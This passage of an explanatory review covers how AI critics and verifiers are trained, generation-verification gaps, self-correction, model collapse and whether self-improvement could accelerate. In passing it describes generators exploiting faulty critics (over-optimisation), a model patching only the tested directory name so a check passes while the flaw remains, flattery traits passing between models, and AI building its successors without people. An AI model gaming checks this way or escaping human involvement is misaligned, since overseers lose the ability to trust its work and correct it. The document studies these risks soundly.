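| Ordinary reinforcement learning only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| In the loop, with its own comments | 29.8% | 39.4% |
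| In the loop, with the reference-trained critic | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A generator that commented on its own answers got 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on the first attempt. The reference-trained critic made more difference over 20 rounds, where the effects of better comments can add up.

Wu and Raghunathan say that the self-commenting generator never saw a reference solution. But its reward still came from known answers. If it followed its own bad advice to a wrong answer, it earned nothing, so training did not reinforce the mistake. In a self-rewarding model, the same bad judgment would have decided the reward. The result shows that a model can learn from its own critiques when an answer key decides which attempts succeed, but not whether it can do so without one.

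### Correct verdicts first, useful advice second

Many problems come with a final answer but no worked solution. An obvious way to train a critic on these is to let the generator revise its answer and reward the critic if the new answer is correct. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried this on school mathematics and found that the critic became too cautious. It left correct answers alone but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. The 3-billion-parameter generator was right 66% of the time by itself, so a critic that approved everything would get about two-thirds of the possible reward.

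They also tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. This critic fixed more mistakes, but it also led the generator to change correct answers. With each of these rewards, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

Xi and colleagues therefore train the critic in two stages. In the first, it earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and its advice doesn't count. In the second, it is also rewarded when the revision is correct:

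`reward = r_refine + β₁ × r_dis − β₂ × KL`

Here r_refine is 1 if the revised answer is correct, and r_dis is the verdict reward from the first stage. KL measures how far the critic has moved from its first-stage version, and the last term penalizes that movement to help the critic keep its ability to judge. The numbers β₁ and β₂ set the weights of these terms.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the small generator solved 36.9% by itself, 46.1% with a critic trained by an earlier method that rewarded only revisions, and 48.6% with the two-stage critic. The critic's verdicts improved much more, from 69.3% correct to 82.8%, but most of that improvement did not lead to better answers. Leaving out the first stage lowered final accuracy by only one point, and a second cycle of both stages raised accuracy to 51.0%. For a much larger generator, with 72 billion parameters, the critic raised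 accuracy by 1.2 points.

Xi and colleagues also gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the correct solutions and had it grade 600 of the critiques. It rated 93.3% of them as high quality. However, all 600 had led the generator from a wrong answer to a right one, so developers can learn little from this result about the critiques that failed, which are the ones they would most need to know about.

For mathematics, the outside signal is the answer key. Xi and colleagues also tried the method on summaries of news articles. No simple rule separates good summaries from bad ones, so they used a reward model instead. The average score of the revised summaries rose from 19.94 with an untrained critic to 20.81 with a trained one. But the same reward model had supplied the training scores, so the test can't show whether readers would prefer the summaries revised with the trained critic.

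### A weaker critic for a stronger model

A person who supervises a very capable model may be worse at the task than the model. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, studied a version of this problem in which a small model critiques a larger one. Their idea is that a critic can give useful feedback on a solution without being able to solve the problem itself. It might only suggest checking a boundary case, and the stronger model can then check it and fix any error.

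On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, the weak model scored 40.0% and the strong one 71.7%. When the strong model revised its answers after reading the weak model's critiques, it scored 75.0%, a gain of two problems. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, a different pair of models gained much more, going from 61.6% to 72.1%.

Part of the larger gain may come simply from giving the strong model a second try. To test how much the quality of a critique mattered, Jin and colleagues looked for critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and gave these to the strong model with all its other answers to the same question. Over 16 tries at each IFEval task, the strong model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks by itself, 88.0% with the harmful critiques and 90.8% with the ordinary ones, so revising seems to have helped almost regardless of what the critique contained.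 The content mattered much more on difficult science questions, where the strong model got 83.8% by itself, 83.3% with harmful critiques and 90.4% with ordinary ones.

For training, Jin and colleagues keep a critique only if the strong model's revised answer is correct and the critique passes a rubric check for relevance and usefulness. They use the rubric because the strong model sometimes corrects itself after a comment unrelated to the error. The strong model, given the critique, then teaches a copy that doesn't receive it, much as Wu and Raghunathan's teacher uses a reference solution. After each pass through the data, the updated model writes new answers and the weak critic comments on them.

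On instruction-following, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% in the sixth pass, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. The peak is the best of ten results on the same 121 questions, so it probably overstates the gain. The average over the ten passes was 40.5%, about two points above the starting accuracy.

Jin and colleagues motivate the method with tasks that lack reliable labels, but their filter uses an answer key to check whether the revised answer is correct. The weak critic replaces only the person who would explain the mistake. Without the key, someone would have to judge the strong model's revision, which a weak supervisor may be unable to do.

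### Tasks without an answer key

For some tasks, a developer can test answers directly and use the results to train a critic. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) describes a critic for proposed machine-learning experiments, trained partly on 15,500 examples labelled by running the experiments. Its verdicts were correct 66.7% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the same model before training and 54.3% for Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Labels like these are expensive because each one requires running an experiment.

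*QED* (2026) describes a system that attempts unsolved mathematical problems, which have no reference proofs and can't be settled by experiment. Its verifier read 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, and experts in the relevant fields agreed with all 17. That is encouraging, but with so few cases, the true share of accepted proofs that are wrong could be as high as 16%. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were valid.

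A verifier's accuracy depends heavily on its design. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), ordinary prompted models missed the flaws planted in 10 research-level proofs, while a system that checked every step found all of them. But the stricter system also failed to approve 3 of 11 valid proofs. It rejected one because the proof relied on an unstated convention that specialists take for granted.

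Open-ended requests, such as for advice or an essay, are harder still. In *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make their own test cases by damaging a response in one respect, for instance by adding an unsupported claim or removing something the user asked for. They know the original is better in that respect because they damaged the other version, much as OpenAI's contractors knew about the bugs they had planted. A candidate verifier has to pick the original from each pair.

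Xu and colleagues rank the candidate verifiers by their *worst* result on any kind of damage, so one that spots 95% of omissions but only 55% of unsupported claims ranks below one that spots 75% of both. The top-ranked verifier then finds a weakness in each new response, guides one revision and selects which version the user gets. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the resulting responses won 59% of comparisons with the model's direct answers, where 50% would mean no difference.

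This method doesn't change any weights, but the system saves lessons from accepted revisions and uses them in later tasks, so a bad verdict can still do lasting harm. The damaged pairs also cover only the faults that a person or model introduced on purpose. Adding a false claim to an essay is easy, but making the essay less insightful without changing anything else is much harder. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that success on these pairs will carry over to real revisions only if the pairs represent the errors in real revisions.

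## How much a model gains from judging itself, and how it goes wrong

A model that trains on its own critiques has no rater to correct it, and when those critiques are its only training signal, it has no answer key either. It may still improve, because recognising an error is often easier than avoiding one. Writing the file-access function, for example, requires a model to choose a method, get every line right and allow for unusual paths, but it can find the fault in a `startswith` check by thinking of one path that breaks it.

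### The generation-verification gap

Solving a sudoku can take a long search, but checking a finished grid takes one pass over its rows, columns and boxes. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls this a computational gap and distinguishes it from a factual gap, such as between recalling a name and picking it from a list, and an aesthetic gap, such as between admiring Shakespeare and writing like him.

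A gap is only useful if the model's answers vary. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If it can tell which attempt is better, it can train on that one.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model could gain this way. A generator f writes many answers to each question, a verifier g scores them, and a program discards those with low scores. The generation-verification gap is then

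`gap(f, g) = accuracy of the answers g keeps − accuracy of all f's answers`

When f and g are the same model, this is the most that one round of filtering can add, apart from side effects such as learning the required answer format. The gain is smaller if the model doesn't fully learn from the answers it keeps.

The experiments used base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and drew 128 answers to each question. On four-by-four sudokus, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17.0 points, so the answers it kept were right about 26% of the time. The smaller Qwen-2 models had almost no gap, so a task as simple to check as a small sudoku can still be too hard for a particular model to check. Some small models also gained nothing from judging their own answers in mathematics.

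Song and colleagues also had models check other models' answers. Stronger verifiers widened the gap, while stronger generators narrowed it because their mistakes were harder to detect. When one model does both jobs, these effects oppose each other. With some verification prompts, models that had used more computation in pre-training closed a larger share of the distance to a perfect score, so better judgment seems to have outweighed subtler mistakes in those cases.

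The gap was almost zero on factual questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41.5% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and filtering added less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues expected this, because a model that has not learned a fact can neither generate the right answer nor identify it.

Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them after each pass through the data. The models learned to confirm the right answer before they could produce it, but this gap usually closed with enough training. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern with share prices, basketball results and lottery numbers, which vary widely in how often they appear in public text.

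The two studies also differed in whose answers the models judged. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers that the models had to reject, whereas Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers. A model's own wrong answer is probably harder to reject, because the model already finds it plausible. Self-training depends on models judging their own answers.

### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

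A critic has to notice that an answer is bad and explain why. Saunders and colleagues compared how well the same model could generate answers, detect whether they had a flaw, and explain the flaw in a critique.

To compare generation, detection and explanation on one scale, the researchers had the model write two answers to each question. They measured generation by the quality of an average answer, and detection by the quality of the answer the model considered less likely to be flawed. For explanation, the model critiqued both answers, people judged whether the critiques identified real and serious faults, and the answer with the milder faults was chosen. If the answers chosen through explanation are as good as those chosen through detection, the model can probably put into words most of the flaws it notices.

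On summaries, detection selected better answers than explanation did, and the difference stayed about the same across model sizes. On tasks with exact answers, detection did better on logic puzzles, while explanation did better on addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that explanation catches up with detection as models grow.

Flaws in the comparison could favour either the critiques or the detector. People threw out bad critiques, so a model could benefit from a lucky objection it had little confidence in. The detector could use clues other than faults, such as a writing style typical of a careless labeller. These models learned to write critiques by imitation, so reinforcement learning might narrow the difference.

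If the difference persists, people will be unable to check possible errors that the model flags but fails to explain. A training program can still turn those flags into labels, but nobody can see the reasons behind them.

### What filtering does to accuracy

Suppose a share *p* of a model's answers are right. Its judge accepts a share *s* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Among the accepted answers, the share that are right is

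`p' = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)`

If 40 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts 80% of the right answers (*s* = 0.8) and 30% of the wrong ones (*f* = 0.3) keeps 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the training set is right. If *s* and *f* are equal, the share of right answers stays at 40%, however strict the judge is. If the judge accepts 60% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, it keeps 24 right and 48 wrong, and the share falls to 33%.

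The same formula is simpler when written as odds:

`p' / (1 − p') = (p / (1 − p)) × (s / f)`

*s* and *f* affect the accuracy only through their ratio. A judge that accepts 8% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones also produces a training set that is 64% right, but it keeps 5 out of 100 answers instead of 50.

A judge's overall accuracy can be misleading. If 90% of a model's answers are right, a judge that approves everything gives the correct verdict 90% of the time and adds nothing. When Davidson and colleagues measure how useful a judge is, they subtract the score it would get by giving every answer the same verdict.

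A judge can also raise the share of right answers in the accepted set without helping the model choose between answers to the same question. This happens if the judge accepts every answer to easy questions and rejects every answer to hard ones. The formula therefore describes useful learning only when *p*, *s* and *f* refer to answers to the same question, or to a group of questions across which the model and the judge each behave similarly.

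Under the formula, if *s* and *f* stay at 0.8 and 0.3 and the model learns to match each filtered set exactly, repeated filtering would raise its accuracy from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. But this assumes that the judge makes new, independent mistakes each time.

Suppose instead that the judge's mistakes are consistent. Of the 60 wrong answers, it always rejects the same 42 and always accepts the other 18. It also always accepts the same 32 right answers. After one round, the model has learned to write only the accepted kinds, so 64% of its answers are right. In the next round, the judge accepts everything, including the remaining wrong answers, because it can't detect their faults. *s* and *f* are then both 1, and improvement stops.

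### Correcting answers without outside feedback

Filtering leaves the answers as they are. Self-correction changes them, so it can damage answers that were already right.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer, then answer again given that review. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 191 right at first, 183 after one revision and 178 after two. Only nine of its first answers were wrong, so even if it fixed them all, changing nine of the 191 right answers (less than 5%) to wrong ones would cancel the gain.

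Earlier studies that reported gains used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues also saw GPT-4's accuracy rise, to 97.5%, when they used that rule. Accuracy can't fall under the rule because right answers are never revised.

On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the help of the answer key. Each question has five options, so when the key shows that the first choice is wrong, two different random guesses among the other four would include the right answer half the time. That alone would raise accuracy to 87.9%, so most of the gain could have come from the key. Without it, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 38.1% after one revision.

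Some of the gains reported for self-correction also came from extra attempts. In a test with GPT-3.5, copies of the model debated mathematics problems and got 83.0% right, using nine responses per problem. Taking the most common of nine independent answers got 88.2% right. Saunders and colleagues had similarly found that choosing among several new summaries worked about as well as revising one summary with a carefully selected critique.

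These are old models, and later results are more mixed. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reports that small models using several existing self-correction methods still often turned right answers into wrong ones. But repeated correction improved accuracy across the models tested. The gains were largest in the early rounds, and smaller when the models had no outside feedback.

The type of task also matters. Chen, Wang and Qu point to evidence that unaided self-correction keeps some value where a task has explicit constraints. A model told to write exactly five sentences can recount them, but it has no similar procedure for discovering that a plausible argument rests on a false premise. The revision prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) includes an instruction to keep the original reasoning if the critique finds no errors, which protects a right answer only if the critic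 doesn't invent a fault in it.

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small commercial models each revise answers about arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection ten times. In the runs with no outside check, a measure of how much the wording changed fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly.

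In other runs, the models received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a fact. The amount of change then rose by 28%, from 0.148 to 0.190. But new wording doesn't necessarily make an answer better, and DeVilling does not report a matching gain in accuracy. The instructions also forbade the models from adding new information except at the check, which made some decline in change likely. The study is better evidence that unaided revision stops producing new material than that a single check makes it productive again.

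Training on revised answers would make such damage last, which is why the answer-key reward behind self-trained verification matters so much.

### Gains that shrink from round to round

Song and colleagues ran several rounds of self-training on school mathematics with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each round, a model judged its own answers and trained on those it accepted. The generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for small and large models.

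In the first round, the two smallest models improved by more than their gap because they also learned to put the final answer in the required format. This made their answers easier to mark, so accuracy alone would have overstated how much their mathematics had improved.

A poor judge can make gains shrink, but they can also shrink with a perfect one. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short programs that transform text. The model received two input-output examples and had to write a program that also worked on hidden examples. An interpreter ran each program, so the model's own judgments did not affect the choice of training data.

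The model trained on its successful programs, then attempted new tasks and trained again on the programs that worked. Strozzi measured the share of test tasks the model solved at least once in eight attempts, and repeated the whole process four times.

| Test tasks | Gain in round one | Gain in round two |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 7.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Harder | 5.1 points | 2.8 points |

In round two, one of the four runs got slightly worse on the easier tasks, so the average gain on those tasks could be due to chance. All four runs improved on the harder tasks, but by less than in round one.

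With eight attempts on the easier tasks, one trained model solved 53.0%, compared with 46.0% for the original. With 64 attempts, the original solved more, 68.0% to 61.5%. The same reversal occurred on the harder tasks, and the original solved more with 64 attempts in all four runs. Training had made some successful programs more common and others so rare that they didn't appear even in 64 attempts.

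Strozzi calls this amplification because the model became more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The experiment covers only one small model, one artificial programming language and two rounds of fine-tuning, so it doesn't establish a limit for all self-training. Strozzi also cites a study in which a model solved problems after much longer reinforcement learning that the original model never solved. Whether gains could ever accelerate depends on more than the judge.

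### What the guarantees for self-rewarding prove

A theoretical result from early 2026 seems more favourable. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, studied a simplified process in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it:

`r(x, y) = log π(y | x)`

The model writes two answers to each question, and a training step similar to DPO makes it favour the one it already considers more likely. Let y* be the model's most likely answer. After *T* rounds with *n* examples each, the share of questions on which the model still gives y* a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most roughly

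`(1 / (γδ√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2) ]`

κ₀ measures how unsure the model is at the start. It is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's top answer. *c* is the lowest probability the model gives its top answer on any question in any round, and γ is the smallest lead that answer has over the runner-up, measured in log-probability. More examples lower the whole bound. More rounds shrink the second term in the brackets, and Fu and colleagues interpret this as the model overcoming a poor start.

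The proof assumes that training can reach the best model for each training objective, and that *c* and γ stay above zero throughout. The condition on *c* therefore assumes some of the stability that is in question. Since *c* is the lowest probability in any round, including the start, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/*c*. The second term is then never larger than the first, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

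A more basic limit is that y*, the model's most likely answer, may be wrong. Suppose a model writes the `startswith` version of the file-access function 60% of the time and a correct version 40% of the time. With one choice of training strength, each round ideally squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The share of `startswith` answers rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. This counts as success under the guarantee, because the model now gives its most likely answer almost every time.

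If the correct version had started at 60%, the same arithmetic would have made the model reliably correct. The theorem can therefore explain why self-rewarding helps on questions the model already gets right more than half the time. It doesn't directly explain the gains Yuan and colleagues reported, because their model gave written scores out of five instead of using its own probabilities.

### How mistakes survive in the loop

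The clearest danger is that training rewards confident mistakes. Suppose a model trains on whichever answer it gives most often. It is right 70% of the time on eight out of ten questions, and 30% of the time on the other two. If training makes the model give its majority answer every time, average accuracy rises from 62% to 80%, but the model never gets the last two questions right.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as circularity. Self-critique gets worse when the critic shares the generator's blind spots, and asking a model to reflect won't supply a fact it lacks. Davidson and colleagues found a related problem with facts that change. After they trained models on a new answer, the models produced it but still confirmed the old one. As a judge, such a model would accept the outdated and current answers equally, so filtering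 would have no effect.

A model may also prefer its own style. Song and colleagues found that every model, when scoring its own answers from 1 to 10, gave 10 most often. This shows leniency, but it can't show favouritism without scores for other models' answers. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a study of literary translation in which revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved faithfulness to the original less, and it moved the text towards the way the revising model normally writes.

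Models don't always prefer their own output, and Davidson and colleagues cite evidence that they can prefer a stronger model's. In self-training, all the candidates usually come from one model, so a preference for its own work can't favour one candidate over another. A more likely problem is that the model prefers its most typical phrasing, which would lead it to choose a familiar answer over an unusual but correct one.

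Training can also make a high score a less reliable sign that an answer is right, because the generator searches for answers that score well. Suppose the critic gives right answers a 9 but mistakenly gives 1% of wrong answers a 10. If the generator writes some right answers and four wrong ones, there is about a 4% chance that a wrong one gets the top score. That chance rises to 63% with 100 wrong answers and to over 99% with 500, even though the critic hasn't changed.

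Reinforcement learning performs a similar search over many updates. The rewards of Kenton and colleagues' generator kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall, which is an example of this *over-optimisation*. Song and colleagues saw a milder form when a model compared its own answers in a knockout tournament. Later rounds generally improved accuracy by less, and Song and colleagues suggest that the surviving wrong answers were increasingly those that benefited from the judge's mistakes.

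Another risk is that training data could carry *hidden traits* that nobody would notice by reading it. Suppose a model that tends to flatter users writes thousands of plain arithmetic solutions, and a second model that started from the same original weights learns to reproduce them. Copying the first model's exact words and symbols can pull the second model's weights towards the first's, and the second model may pick up some of the tendency to flatter.

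A critic could check every sum correctly and still fail to stop a habit of flattery from passing to the next model, because the solutions themselves contain no flattery. Self-training is especially prone to this because the successive models share their starting weights. The effect on any one habit might be small, but an arithmetic test would not reveal it.

The remaining failure is loss of variety. In Song and colleagues' experiments, later models were more likely than earlier ones to solve a problem within a few attempts, but less likely to solve it within many. They suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. Strozzi's model showed the same pattern even with an exact checker, so errors in judging can't be the only cause.

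Model collapse is when a model trains repeatedly on model-written data and its output becomes narrower or worse. A rare kind of answer can vanish by chance alone. If it makes up 1% of a model's output, a sample of 100 answers will contain none of it about 37% of the time. The next model, if trained only on such a sample, has no example of it to learn from.

### What fresh data can prevent

The usual reply is that collapse happens only when the model's own data replaces outside data. If developers keep human-written data in the training set, or add new data each round, the next model can learn rare answers from a source other than the previous model.

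A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a correct method for handling symlinks makes up 1% of good code, and each round of self-training loses a fifth of whatever share it has. After ten rounds, it makes up about 0.11% of the model's answers. Now suppose that a quarter of each round's training data comes from outside and still contains the method at 1%. If *q* is the share in one round, the next share is

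`q_next = 0.75 × 0.8 × q + 0.25 × 1%`

The share settles at 0.625%, so the method becomes less common but doesn't disappear. A larger portion of outside data would keep the share closer to its original level.

The reply works well against the claim that training on model-written text must end in collapse. Song and colleagues also mention earlier work in which a reliable verifier helped prevent collapse. But preventing collapse doesn't make a model better. Fresh data about file handling won't correct a model's confident mistakes about medicine, and a generator trained partly on examples from people can still exploit a faulty critic.

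Strozzi's experiment partly separates these effects. Each round brought new tasks, and the interpreter provided a reliable outside signal. While producing training data, the model went from finding an average of 2.8 distinct working programs per solved task to 4.1, so it did not degenerate. Its gains still shrank, and it solved fewer tasks than the original model when both had 64 attempts.

Truly external data may also become harder to obtain. Davidson and colleagues warn that models now write much of the text that later models will train on. Newly collected text can therefore repeat an older model's errors, including outdated facts.

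### Ranking the evaluators

Chen, Wang and Qu put formal verifiers at the top of their ranking of evaluators and a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. The other evaluators described so far fit between them roughly in this order:

| Evaluator, strongest first | What it checks | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, such as Lean | Every step of a formal proof | A formal statement that doesn't express the intended claim |
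| Software tests or an exact interpreter | A program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Faults that appear only on other inputs |
| Answer key | The final answer | Bad reasoning that happens to reach it |
| Expert with enough time and suitable tools | Anything the expert understands | Subtle faults and gaps in the expert's knowledge |
| Critic or reward model trained on outside labels | Faults similar to those in its training | New kinds of fault, and answers that exploit its weaknesses |
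| The generator under a judging prompt | Faults the model can recognise | Mistakes shared by the generator and the judge |
| The model's own confidence | How likely the model considers its answer | Any confident mistake |

The order is only a guide. An expert who understands symlinks is a better judge of the file-access function than a test suite that checks only two easy paths. A reward model trained on careful labels may also be more reliable than a tired rater.

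Chen, Wang and Qu observe that self-improvement has been strongest where the evaluator ranks highest. Part of this pattern may come from the tasks, since mathematics and code allow many attempts and have clear standards of success. Advice and essays might be harder to improve even with an excellent judge. But the evaluator also seems to matter when the task is held constant. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 improved on mathematics problems when the answer key controlled the revisions and got worse on the same problems when it relied on its own judgment.

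A strong evaluator also doesn't guarantee a good critique. Tayal and colleagues note that a model may get an accurate error message from a tool and still misidentify the cause. In the file-access task, a test can show that `/safedir_backup/passwords.txt` opens when it shouldn't. The model might then block only that directory name, which passes the test but leaves the prefix check in place.

Combining imperfect judgments can help when they are wrong about different answers. Song and colleagues asked the largest Qwen-2 model for verdicts in three ways, which separately gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7 points. All three verdicts came from one model, so a wrong answer that it accepts under every prompt would still be kept.

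## When repeated self-improvement would speed itself up

In the experiments by Song and colleagues and by Strozzi, self-training gained less with each round. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines could design ever better machines, with gains that would grow each round. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first machine able to start it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

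Jürgen Schmidhuber later described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the new version would serve its stated goal better. Chen, Wang and Qu point out that both ideas came decades before anyone could plausibly try to build such a system. Parts of the process are now ordinary engineering. Models rewrite the software that surrounds them, and systems such as AlphaEvolve discover algorithms that developers use to build further AI.

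Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) warns that an AI system could design and develop its own successor without people if AI systems take over enough of AI development and have enough computing power. Anthropic says that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He works at Anthropic and co-wrote its essay.

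Clark's forecast is about who builds the next AI system. A system could build its successor without working any faster than people do, and without making it easier for that successor to build the next one.

### Improving, repeating and accelerating

People who talk about self-improving AI may be making any of three claims:

- *Improvement*: a model helps to make a better version of itself.
- *Repetition*: the better version does the same, and so on for many rounds.
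- *Acceleration*: each round makes the next one larger or faster.

The self-rewarding model improved, and the meta-rewarding model repeated the process four times, but neither experiment showed acceleration. Yang, Xerri and colleagues define self-improvement as autonomous, meaning that the loop runs without continuing human annotation or correction, and continuous, meaning that each round builds on the results of earlier ones. A process can meet this definition without accelerating, because each round can build on earlier results and still bring improvement no faster than the round before.

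Self-improvement can speed itself up while people still do some of the research. A team that works faster with an AI assistant, and uses the time it saves to build a better assistant, is already in a feedback loop. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR thought the report's argument missed the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI does all of it.

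### When the gains add up to a limit

Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 units of ability. The total then depends on how each later gain compares with the one before:

| Rounds completed | Each gain half the last | Every gain the same | Each gain a tenth larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 50 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 100 | 159.4 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 200 | 572.7 |

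The halving gains, 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, get closer and closer to 20 but never pass it. Equal gains have no limit, but they don't accelerate. If *r* is the ratio of each gain to the previous one, and is not exactly 1, the total after *n* rounds is

`10 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)`

The total approaches 10 / (1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1, and grows faster and faster for as long as *r* stays above 1.

Two effects determine *r*. A better model makes research more productive, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Suppose each round makes research 30% more productive, while the next improvement of the same size takes 40% more work. Then *r* is 1.3 / 1.4, or about 0.93, and the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. If the next improvement takes only 20% more work, *r* is about 1.08 and the gains grow. Nobody can measure either effect precisely enough to be confident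 about a difference this small.

Weak feedback can still have a large effect. When *r* is 1.3 / 1.4, the gains eventually add up to 140, or 14 times the first gain.

The length of each round matters as well. If every gain is a tenth larger than the last but takes a fifth longer to achieve, progress per month slows down. Progress speeds up if the gains stay the same size but each round takes a tenth less time than the one before. If the first of these shrinking rounds took six months, an infinite number of rounds would in theory fit into five years. In practice, rounds would stop getting shorter when they reached the minimum time for a training run.

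The choice of scale can also hide acceleration. If a model's error rate falls from 40% to 20%, then 10%, then 5%, it gains fewer points each round even though it halves its errors every time. Any test scored out of 100 will show shrinking gains as a model nears the top. This effect probably doesn't explain Strozzi's result, because his models still failed about half of the easier tasks.

### What a critic contributes

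A critic can increase *r* only by improving the parts of research it helps with. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides research into six parts, using a list from the research organisation Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. A critic helps most with building and analysing, because both produce something it can check for faults.

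At Anthropic, a Claude model reviews proposed changes to the company's code. Anthropic estimated from past claude.ai incidents that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before they reached users. The estimate is the company's own and doesn't count false alarms. In research, catching a bug early could save more than the time needed to fix it, because a bug in the data-loading code can ruin a whole training run.

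Suppose an experiment takes three days to code, two days to check the code and results, and five days to run. A perfect critic that worked instantly would cut the total from ten days to eight, so research would go 25% faster. If a model also wrote the code instantly, the total would fall to five days, and research would go twice as fast as it did originally. Further improvements in coding and checking would save no more time, because the run would still take five days.

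This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. At Anthropic, human code review became a new bottleneck as the company's models wrote more code.

A critic doesn't run experiments or supply computing power or new data about the world. A very good one might still reduce the number of experiments by showing that some aren't worth running. But in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that meaningful progress in algorithms tends to go with access to computing power. He sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made on the way to larger systems.

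An episode at OpenAI also suggests that computing power is scarce. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because early tests suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of GPUs (the chips used for training) assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI examined. Researchers used more GPUs for other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall, so they apparently had plenty of other experiments to run.

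### Predicting experiments instead of running them

A critic that could predict the results of experiments would be valuable because experiments are so expensive. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a model to propose better ways of training other language models, such as a different architecture or optimisation method. Testing a proposal requires training a model with it, which takes about 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip for a model with 486 million parameters. Reinforcement learning might need results for 25,600 proposals, which Lin and colleagues estimate would cost over $16 million.

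Their system, LM2LM, avoids most of these runs. One language model proposes a change, and another, whose weights stay fixed, predicts how much the change would help. The predictor bases its answer on records of real experiments in its prompt. The proposer's reward increases with the predicted gain, with a bonus for unusual ideas and a lower reward for repeating old ones.

The predictor acts as a verifier for experiments, so over-optimisation is a risk here too. The proposer can get a higher reward by finding proposals that the predictor overrates. Lin and colleagues therefore periodically pause to run some of the proposals with the highest predictions and add the measured results to the predictor's records. When they left the records unchanged, the predictor eventually ranked new proposals worse than chance.

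The trained proposer was tested on tasks it had not seen in training. For models that write text one piece at a time, as most language models do, its proposals reduced the prediction error on unseen text by an average of 0.017 bits per byte. Proposals from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol reduced it by about 0.006, with or without 300 experimental records to read. Before training, the proposer's proposals had made the models worse on average.

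But LM2LM beat GPT-6-sol with the records in only 51.7% of direct comparisons on these models, so its higher average seems to come from some much better proposals rather than from being right more often. About 39% of its proposals made the model worse.

LM2LM comes closer to recursive self-improvement than a critic that only comments on answers, because its proposals change how models are trained. But Lin and colleagues did not use those proposals to build a better proposer. The proposer has 27 billion parameters, and a change that helps a model with 486 million parameters might not help one that large.

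In an earlier case, in 2024, a language model invented a training algorithm called DiscoPOP after generating and testing many versions, according to the Japanese company Sakana AI. Like DPO, DiscoPOP trains models on preferences, and self-rewarding models depend on this kind of algorithm. A developer could use DiscoPOP to train the next model, but one better algorithm brings a single gain. The gains would grow only if the next model were also better at inventing algorithms.

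### Agents that ran a whole project

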